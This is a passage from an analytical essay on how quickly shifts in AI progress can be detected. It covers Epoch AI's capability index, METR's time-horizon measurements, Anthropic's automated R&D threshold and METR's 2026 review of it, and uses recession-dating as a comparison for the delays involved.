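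In August 2025, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put that year's doubling time at about 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. He had thought even faster progress was plausible, and he judged the actual pace to be probably somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much faster. METR was more cautious, and in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) described the growth it measured over 2025 as consistent with historical trends.

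Epoch AI published its two estimates no earlier than 17 December 2025, the release date of the newest model in its data.

| | ECI growth up 90% | Time horizon growth up 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the bend, by Epoch AI's estimate | April 2024 | October 2024 |
| First public suspicion | None found before Epoch AI's estimate | March 2025, 5 months later |
| First published estimate of the bend | At least 20 months later | At least 14 months later |

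Both publication lags are longer than the NBER has ever taken to announce the start of a recession. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because nobody had the job of announcing changes in AI trends, and Epoch AI did not launch its index until 2025. A developer could also have acted on a suspicion after five months, which would have been much better than waiting 14 months for a published estimate.

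The lags also depend on uncertain dates. When METR's data is refitted repeatedly, each time without a random fifth of the models, the break in time horizons usually falls between February and May 2024, well before Epoch AI's October date, and occasionally as early as the start of 2023. The April date for the ECI is also questionable because OpenAI did not release the first reasoning models until September.

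This may be because the fit requires the old and new lines to meet. If scores jump and then rise faster, such a fit can accommodate the jump only by starting the steeper line too early. Epoch AI's separate lines for reasoning models and earlier ones show both a jump and a steeper slope. The two lines would meet before the first reasoning models came out if they were extended backwards. If September is the better date, the ECI lag was about 15 months rather than 20.

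An analyst with the index might have had a signal by December 2024, three months after the first reasoning models and eight months after April 2024. Scores were much noisier then. In Epoch AI's data, the interval around GPT-4o, released in May 2024, is nearly 13 points wide, which implies a standard deviation of about 4 points and an alarm at a gap of 8. OpenAI's o1, released that December, scores 142.3, roughly eight to ten points above the old trend. The December date is optimistic, because o1's score relies partly on benchmarks that did not exist at the time. Still, it suggests that more than half of the lag came from having no index to watch, and the rest from noise.

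### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

A curve with more adjustable parts will nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, so a better fit alone is poor evidence of a bend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (16 April 2026) instead judged curves by how well they predicted the scores of later models. The researchers fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, predicted the scores of models released over the next six months and measured the error. They then added the next model and repeated this.

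They compared eight curves: a single straight line, two separate lines for reasoning and other models, a line with one possible bend, four curves that accelerate smoothly, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. They applied each curve to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. A model released between two others can make progress look faster just by adding a data point, so they also ran versions that weighted each day equally rather than each release.

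The ECI, time horizons and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across these three measures, the pair of separate lines did best. It has a jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. This speed-up is larger than Epoch AI's earlier figures of 90 and 40 per cent.

For each measure on its own, several accelerating curves predicted about equally well, and Epoch AI could not settle on one growth rate. These curves are similar over the past but diverge widely over the next few years. If progress follows a pair of straight lines, it is steady again at a higher rate, but if it follows a hyperbola, every future buffer will be shorter than the last. Two years after the bend, the data were enough to show that progress had sped up, but not whether it had settled at a higher rate or was still accelerating.

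WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't concentrated on in recent reinforcement learning. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. They are weak evidence of acceleration in skills that are harder to check, which may include some of the skills most important to safety frameworks.

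The test also relied partly on hindsight. The best pair of lines separates reasoning models from non-reasoning ones, a division that an analyst in mid-2024 had no reason to choose.

### Could the scale have created the bend?

Going from 130 to 140 on the ECI does not necessarily take as much improvement as going from 140 to 150, because index points have no natural unit. The spacing between models depends on the formula's assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores show only which models are better, not by how much, so the index could be rescaled to make a straight trend bend or a bend disappear while keeping the models in the same order.

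Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, areas that suit reasoning models. These benchmarks also separate models of similar ability about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. If the formula doesn't fully distinguish sharper tests from faster progress, steady progress will seem to speed up when the new tests come into use.

METR's tasks could have the same effect. The easiest quarter or so are mostly very short actions from a separate collection, and the trend steepens at about the point where models finish those and move on to longer tasks. A long task is roughly a chain of short steps, so a small improvement at each step looks much bigger on long tasks, as it does on a cyber test with 32 stages. If both measures bent for this kind of reason, their agreement about 2024 is not independent confirmation. WeirdML, a single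 benchmark, shows no bend, which fits this explanation as well as it fits Epoch AI's.

Later work on METR's data supports part of the objection. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking a person between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models crossed most of this easier range during the supposed acceleration. GPT-4o (May 2024) had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) had a horizon of about an hour.

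But the uneven scale probably exaggerated the acceleration of 2024 rather than creating it, because horizons kept growing quickly after models had left the easy stretch. METR's January estimates rise from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. That is a doubling about every 113 days, compared with 196 days for the trend since 2019. Fithian found that difficulty rises fairly evenly in this range. Two models are weak evidence for a growth rate, however, and the 1.5-fold sharper benchmarks could still account for some of the bend in the ECI.

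A more direct reply is that warning time is measured in months, which, unlike index points, have a natural unit. If a developer defines both its alarm level and its threshold by test results, the time a model takes to get from one to the other doesn't depend on how the scale between them is spaced. The objection is much more damaging to a developer that states its buffer in index points and divides by the trend to get months. That calculation assumes that the points just below the threshold will take as long as the earlier ones did, and the way the index is built doesn't ensure this.

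### Models outgrow the tests

Time horizon estimates for the leading models have become less precise over time, which makes a bend harder to detect. Estimating a model's horizon depends on its failures on long tasks, and a model that succeeds at nearly everything has only a few. METR's January estimates and Cotra's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show how quickly the uncertainty grew. The last column converts the width of each interval into months of progress, using METR's estimate that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023.

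| Model | Time horizon | 95% interval | Width in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 16 |

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 covers 16 months of progress, so that reading alone could not reveal a four-month jump. Comparisons between models are more precise than these intervals suggest, because the intervals include the uncertainty from choosing a new set of tasks, and the models were all tested on the same tasks. An error in the tasks shifts every model's horizon to some extent, and much of it cancels out when METR estimates growth.

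In January METR increased the number of its tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. That reduced the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Three weeks later METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose upper limit is more than five times its central estimate, so the improvement lasted less than one generation of models. On 8 May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR posted its notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had not published horizons for several other recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each missing model also delays detection, by two months in the example above.

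Replacing the tasks can change the measured trend even when the models stay the same. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones. On the old tasks, the interval for the period since 2023 (129 to 211 days) overlapped heavily with the interval for the whole trend since 2019 (162 to 223 days). On the new tasks, the interval for the recent period was 107 to 161 days, and the two no longer overlapped. Estimates for the same models had shifted, with GPT-4's horizon falling by up to 57 per cent, depending on the version, and GPT-5's rising by 55 per cent. METR thinks the new tasks are better, and it may be right, but an analyst who combined old and new results could easily have mistaken the change of tasks for a change in the trend.

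The human times are uncertain too, because METR had measured how long people take for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the intervals around the horizons widened by 14 per cent. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 per cent, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The doubling time is therefore more reliable than any model's horizon, which helps in detecting bends but not in judging whether a model has reached an alarm level. He could not test whether METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks, though, and that could change the doubling time as well.

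Longer tasks would reduce the uncertainty, but two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. By the time people have finished, models may be too capable for those tasks to measure too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The update includes more open-ended tasks and much longer ones with estimated human times, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

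The open-ended tasks address Epoch AI's concern that the measured acceleration may be confined to work a computer can check. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged the results. Human scoring is slower than automatic scoring and varies with the judge, which adds delay and noise. The staff considered none of the evaluations useful, so a count of useful evaluations would not show an acceleration in this skill until a model produced the first one.

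## Anthropic's threshold for the pace of AI progress

Most capability thresholds describe something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a weapon. Anthropic also has one for how fast AI is improving. To know whether it has crossed that threshold, the company must judge from noisy scores whether the trend has bent. Several people tried to answer that question during 2026 and reached different conclusions from much the same evidence.

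### What the threshold requires

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy contains a threshold for automated research and development (R&D), which the company currently applies only to research on AI itself. It can meet the threshold in two ways. One is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has four conditions:

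1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in overall AI capabilities at double the earlier rate.
2. The earlier rate is the fastest it saw over at least three model generations without much help from AI. The new rate must also be double what the company would expect without that help.
3. It must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to AI taking over research or engineering work, rather than to more staff or more computing power, for example.
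4. Progress must seem likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

Doubling the rate of progress means making as much progress in one year as was previously made in two. Anthropic points out that this is harder to reach than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

Anthropic watches AI research closely because faster AI progress could make all the other dangers on its list arrive sooner. If the pace doubles, the buffer before every other threshold lasts half as long. Crossing the threshold for pace therefore also means that warnings about the other dangers may come too late.

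Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to run ambitious security projects to defend against the best-equipped attackers, log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems. It also plans to test its models' behaviour systematically and to have an internal team that is better than its paid outside testers at finding ways around its safeguards. It recommends more for the whole industry, including security that would stop even a company's own chief executive from misusing its models, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard unilaterally.

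Anthropic wants this threshold to catch the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones that then help even more, but admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". It added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it in two the following March, and revised the current version in April and again in July 2026. The July revision dealt with a case in which AI tools make research much faster while other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that this case would not meet the threshold, because the two effects might continue to cancel out.

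### How to calculate a slope ratio

The slope of a trend is the number of points that capability scores gain per year. To calculate a slope ratio, an analyst chooses a breakpoint, fits one line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divides the second slope by the first. The ratio depends heavily on the choice of breakpoint when only a few models have come out since then.

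Suppose only one model has come out since the breakpoint. If it scores g points above the old line, t years after the breakpoint, and the old slope is s, then

slope ratio = 1 + g/(s × t)

The table uses an old slope of 15.5 points a year and an imaginary model that scores 6 points above the old line.

| Breakpoint, before the new model | Gain expected on the old trend | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
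| 2 months | 2.6 points | 3.3 |
| 4 months | 5.2 points | 2.2 |
| 6 months | 7.8 points | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 15.5 points | 1.4 |

The model and its score are the same in every row, but the ratio is above Anthropic's threshold in two rows and below it in the other two. Choosing the breakpoint that fits the data best doesn't solve the problem, because the best fit will often put the bend just before an unusually good model, which gives the highest ratio.

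More models make the ratio less sensitive to this choice, but they take time to come out. In the example from the last section, a new model comes out every two months and scores scatter by 2 points. Even an analyst who knew exactly what the old trend was and when it bent would need nine releases, or a year and a half, to tell a ratio of 1.9 from one of 2.0.

A test can measure a model's capabilities immediately, but the pace of progress can only be measured over time, so a threshold that relies on observed progress is always triggered after the acceleration has begun. The words "or expect" in Anthropic's definition allow the company to act earlier, based on a forecast.

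### Claude Mythos Preview and the two ratios

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and published slope ratios for it based on the AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a commentary on the results, gives both sets of figures.

| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 points a year | 1.86 |
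| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 points a year | 67.4 points a year | 4.28 |

The higher ratio implies that Anthropic made about 8.6 months of progress in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Scores read off Anthropic's chart suggest a smaller gain, from about 153 to about 161, which is roughly six months of progress at the old pace.

Anthropic did not conclude that it had crossed its threshold, mainly because it considered the gains it could identify "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". The people responsible for the advances told staff in interviews that the models of the time had not helped much. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details would reveal its research. It gave outside reviewers more information.

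A larger training run is another possible explanation. Leaked information suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models larger than Opus. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that training it took around 10²⁷ operations. A run of that size would fit the long-term growth in training computation, so it couldn't by itself explain a score above the trend. The guess may also be too high, because Kaplan has since written that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models usually are.

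Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was only 1.0 AECI points above the old trend line, compared with 5.8 for Mythos Preview. This is what one would expect if Mythos Preview had gained from its size and the smaller Opus models had not. It is weaker evidence about whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research, because Anthropic had probably done most of the work on Opus 4.7 before Mythos Preview could help. Anthropic said it didn't know whether the steeper slope would continue.

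An analyst in April therefore had one model far above the trend, one close to it, and two ratios, one above the threshold and one below it. Waiting for more models was reasonable, but if the pace had doubled, every month of waiting used up two months of buffer.

### The August Risk Report

In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, which described its models as of 15 July, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had considerably sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

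METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from the figures in it that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". On a trend of 15.5 points a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is less than half a point a year, far smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score. The public wording was accurate for the central estimate, but it omitted the uncertainty that mattered most for judging how close the company was to its threshold.

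METR (2026) had already reviewed the equivalent section of the February Risk Report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that research would speed up greatly before AI could automate all of it.

On 5 November, METR published its judgement on the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold".

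METR's review came 113 days after the date it concerned. In that time, a developer working at 1.9 times its old pace makes as much progress as it used to make in about seven months. The review took this long partly because it was thorough, as METR did it during a longer investigation inside Anthropic. A quicker review would probably have had less evidence, but this one came out too late to give any warning about the models it covered.

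### METR's access and what Anthropic redacted

METR's larger study, also published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside examination of the pace of progress at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI.

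The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. METR did not ask to use those models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information, but Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and improving capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that question.

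METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect METR's future access.

The redactions limit how far others can check the result. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted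 that the redactions made them harder to check.

Anthropic's reason is partly convincing, because publishing a method that doubles the pace of research could shorten everyone's warning time. But withholding the evidence leaves readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to put it together.

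### METR's estimate of the pace

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. They based this judgement on the redacted evidence and on the AECI, which gave the following estimates.

| Analysis of AECI scores | Growth since October 2025, relative to before |
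|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models only | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative methods | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× |

The 95 per cent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR tried different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The AECI shares this weakness with the ECI, because the distances between scores depend partly on the formula.

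The ratio also depends on the earlier pace used as the baseline. Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later growth look larger than it was. If the new pace is 29.5 points a year, an earlier pace of 15.5 gives a ratio of 1.9, but if the earlier pace should have been 18, the ratio is 1.6. Anthropic partly guards against this by requiring a comparison with its fastest sustained rate, so a slow period can't serve as the baseline.

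METR offers two explanations for why its estimate is lower, at 1.4, when it includes all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the company's acceleration and the correct figure would be well below its threshold. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a poorer guide to real capability and leave the estimate of 1.9 largely intact. The ratio for all developers could also be lower because Anthropic sped up more than its competitors did. Anthropic's threshold concerns "AI aggregate capabilities", and the policy does not specify whose models count.

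Adding unreleased internal models changed the shape of the trend more than it changed the ratio. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had estimated a ratio of about 1.7 in a system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) for one of its Haiku models, and that the recent internal models raised this to about 1.9. The internal models also made it much less plausible that progress had jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and then returned to its old pace, as one could argue from the public models alone.

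This matters more for planning than the change from 1.7 to 1.9, because a lasting change of slope, unlike a single jump, shortens every later buffer. METR could see the difference because it had scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees could start using them. An outside analyst who dates models by their public release has fewer data points and gets them later.

All these estimates concern tasks with clear instructions and easily graded answers, and METR is uncertain how well they reflect progress in less tidy work. Models are also approaching the maximum score on the internal benchmarks, which would tend to hide an acceleration. The result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Greenblatt, for instance, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

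### Five answers in nine days

Anthropic made its most prominent statements about the threshold in documents for investors, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. On 2 November it amended its share-offering document to say that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, adds that Anthropic had not yet found that any current model crossed the threshold and was still assessing the data. The company also said that it had no plan to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, and that it was considering changes to its policy to preserve human control.

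Four days later, Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and had not seen the redacted evidence. She compared METR's published findings with Anthropic's definition and concluded that both main conditions seemed to hold, because the pace had roughly doubled and AI was probably the main reason it was still so high.

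On 10 November, Anthropic amended the document again and announced that it had met the threshold. It said it based this conclusion on future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before the announcement, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

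| Date in 2026 | Source | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November | Anthropic | It may meet the threshold imminently |
| 5 November | METR | The models of 15 July had plausibly crossed it |
| 6 November | Cotra | Anthropic has already crossed it |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 has not met it |
| 10 November | Anthropic | It has met the threshold, based on expected progress |

As Zinner points out, Anthropic's last two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. But some duties in the policy depend on which model is involved. Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the automated R&D threshold. If the company as a whole has met the threshold but none of its models has, it isn't clear that this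 duty applies. Anthropic had not yet changed the wording as of 2 December, when it still listed version 3.4 as its current policy.

The determination of 10 November came 118 days after 15 July. If METR's suspicion about the July models is right, warning time was negative by almost four months. A stricter reader could say that Anthropic should have acted in August, because its private estimate was already close to two and its definition counts a doubling that it only expects. The best reply is that Anthropic thought at the time that its estimate was probably too high, and that the conditions also require a judgement about the cause.

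### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on what caused the speedup. If Anthropic sped up by hiring more people, progress will accelerate further only if it keeps hiring at a higher rate. If AI is responsible, each better model may speed up work on the next, and the old trend would no longer hold. Cotra warns that, by simple extrapolation, such a loop would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

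METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It stressed that this estimate was subjective and very uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share. One researcher said people now tried many more ideas because they no longer had to spend a day or two coding each one, while another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration.

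The threshold does not require AI to account for all of the change. If AI supplied 80 per cent of the extra pace in METR's main estimate, it raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7, and other factors supplied the rest. AI alone would not have doubled the pace, but the doubling could still be "substantially attributable" to it.

#### From faster researchers to faster progress

Anthropic employees have estimated AI's contribution to their own productivity in polls. In April, 130 employees answered an optional poll about Mythos Preview, and on average they thought it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. In October, an informal poll about Anthropic's best internal model gave an average of about twelve times.

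These answers probably overstate the effect. People find it hard to judge how long their work would have taken without AI, and many now do different work because AI has made it easier. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt took the April figure to mean that AI was as useful as having staff do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. He thought this very unlikely. METR also treated the October poll as very loose evidence.

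Even an accurate figure for productivity would not give the pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra explains how a doubling of overall progress might require a much larger speed-up of researchers:

1. Capability grows through larger training runs and through better algorithms. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double the total, perhaps two to three times as fast.
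2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of researchers' speed, so researchers must become four to nine times as fast.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and faster progress uses them up sooner. After several months, researchers might need to be about ten times as fast just to keep up the doubled pace.

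Other estimates of this relationship vary widely. In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that the overall pace of progress would double when researchers became about 3.5 times as fast. Greenblatt estimated that researchers working four times as fast would multiply the overall pace by about 1.75. Anthropic thought in April that a doubling would take roughly ten times the productivity gain in its survey, or about forty times normal productivity.

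The table compares these estimates by assuming that the overall pace is proportional to a fixed power of researchers' speed. The last column shows what the October poll would imply if its answers were accurate.

| Estimate | Researcher speed-up needed to double the pace | Overall pace if researchers are 12 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| METR's July note | 3.5× | 4.0× |
| Greenblatt | 5.6× | 2.7× |
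| Cotra | 10× | 2.1× |
| Anthropic in April | 40× | 1.6× |

If AI has raised the pace about 1.7 times, the October poll best fits an estimate between Cotra's and Anthropic's. If the July note is right instead, AI needs to have made researchers only about 2.7 times as fast, and the staff overestimated its help more than fourfold. Nobody can tell from public evidence which is closer to the truth, so the polls help little in deciding whether AI caused the doubling.

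#### The case for research computing power

The economist Karthik Tadepalli thinks METR attributed too much of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. In Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, he argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, which is separate from the computing power used to test ideas.

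He uses a formula from Greenblatt in which

progress in algorithms ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If AI multiplies labour by K and the company multiplies its research computing power by K, progress is also multiplied by K. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55 per cent of the increase and computing power 45 per cent. Applying this split to METR's 80 per cent attributes 44 per cent of the whole acceleration to AI and 36 per cent to research computing power. Other causes account for the remaining 20 per cent.

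Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of Tadepalli's post, lists the main objections and his replies. Extra computing power may become more expensive as a company buys more or takes it away from customers, which would limit how much the company adds. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share reaches 80 per cent only if the cost of an additional unit rises about 2.5 times with every doubling. Anthropic may also have been slow to move its computing power to research. For that delay to support METR's figure, Anthropic must have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year, and Tadepalli would be "shocked" if a leading developer managed such an important resource so badly.

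A third objection is that labour may matter far more than the formula assumes, with a split between labour and computing power closer to 90 to 10. Tadepalli replies that developers spend more on research computing power than on staff, which would make little sense if computing power contributed so little. Anthropic could probably also afford the increase. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd put its revenue growth at about tenfold a year.

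Researchers' comments to METR fit Tadepalli's argument. One said that writing code no longer limited their work, and that only ideas and computing power did. But these comments don't show how much Anthropic increased its research computing power, which Tadepalli infers from what a sensible company would do. METR had access to internal data that he did not, although it can't show readers the evidence behind its own estimate.

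The two figures may also measure different things. In Tadepalli's account, Anthropic buys more computing power because AI has made its researchers more productive. Without AI, it would lose both the faster researchers and its reason for buying much of the extra computing power, so nearly the full 80 per cent would be due to AI. If Anthropic had AI but could not get more computing power for research, it would keep only the part that comes from faster researchers. METR's figure is closer to the total effect of AI, and Tadepalli's is closer to the effect of AI when computing power is held fixed.

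Anthropic's definition doesn't specify which question to ask. It requires only that a substantial contribution from AI be plausible, and 44 per cent is arguably substantial. The dispute therefore matters more for the last condition, that progress will accelerate further. If much of the progress comes from research computing power, a shortage of chips or a legal limit on research computing could slow the loop. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Tadepalli thinks this is because Anthropic can keep adding computing power.

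### Google's different result

In October 2026, while METR was still at Anthropic, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and greater investment.

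A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, seemed to take a different view. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that, in an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

The simplest explanation is that things changed between the two statements, or that the executive's statement, made while promoting his products, was less careful than the technical report's. Both could also be accurate if AI is doing a growing share of the work while research gets harder, so that a lab needs the help just to maintain its old pace. Anthropic considered this case in July, and under its definition such a lab would not have crossed the threshold.

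## What the recession record implies for AI

The argument that people will be late to recognise changes in AI trends rests on a comparison with economics. Economists and AI forecasters both extrapolate from sparse, noisy data. Trends rarely change, so forecasters get little practice at predicting changes and usually do well by assuming the trend will continue. When a change comes, they adjust too slowly. If this also holds for AI, people will recognise an acceleration months after it starts, as economists do with recessions.

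### Sparse data and rare changes

AI forecasters have much less data than economists. An and colleagues could study 153 recession years in 63 countries, and American unemployment figures come out every month. Epoch AI's index goes back only to December 2021, and Epoch advises caution with estimates from before 2023, which leaves about four years of reasonably good scores.

Economic measures such as the unemployment rate also keep working in a deep recession, but a capability test loses its value once models can do nearly everything on it. Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that METR's tasks included 19 estimated to take a person more than eight hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Companies' private tests have the same problem. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in its August judgement that AI had not yet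 doubled the speed of its research, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

The claim that changes are rare fits AI less well. About one country-year in eight was a recession in An and colleagues' data. Epoch AI's index covers five years, with two probable bends in that time, one in 2024 and one that began around October 2025.

How often speed-ups begin affects how seriously to take an alarm. An analyst might raise an alarm whenever a model scores 4 points above the trend. If a 1.3-fold speed-up begins in one year out of ten, about 44 per cent of alarm years are genuine. If one begins in two years out of five, about 82 per cent are. Two speed-ups are far too few to establish a rate, and both may belong to one long acceleration, but they are a reason to act on weaker evidence than an economist would accept.

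### How AI forecasters have done

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, though a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have forecast well.

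Todd also scored himself. LiveCodeBench Pro, in the table, consists of programming problems.

| Question | Other forecasters | Todd | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Mostly lower than Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Lower than Todd on average | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Mostly 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
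| Annualised revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters, for OpenAI and Anthropic) | $225 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Most of these forecasters predicted the right direction but misjudged the size of the change, like the economists who lowered their growth forecasts before a recession but not by enough. Most also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Todd's own revenue forecast may turn out too high.

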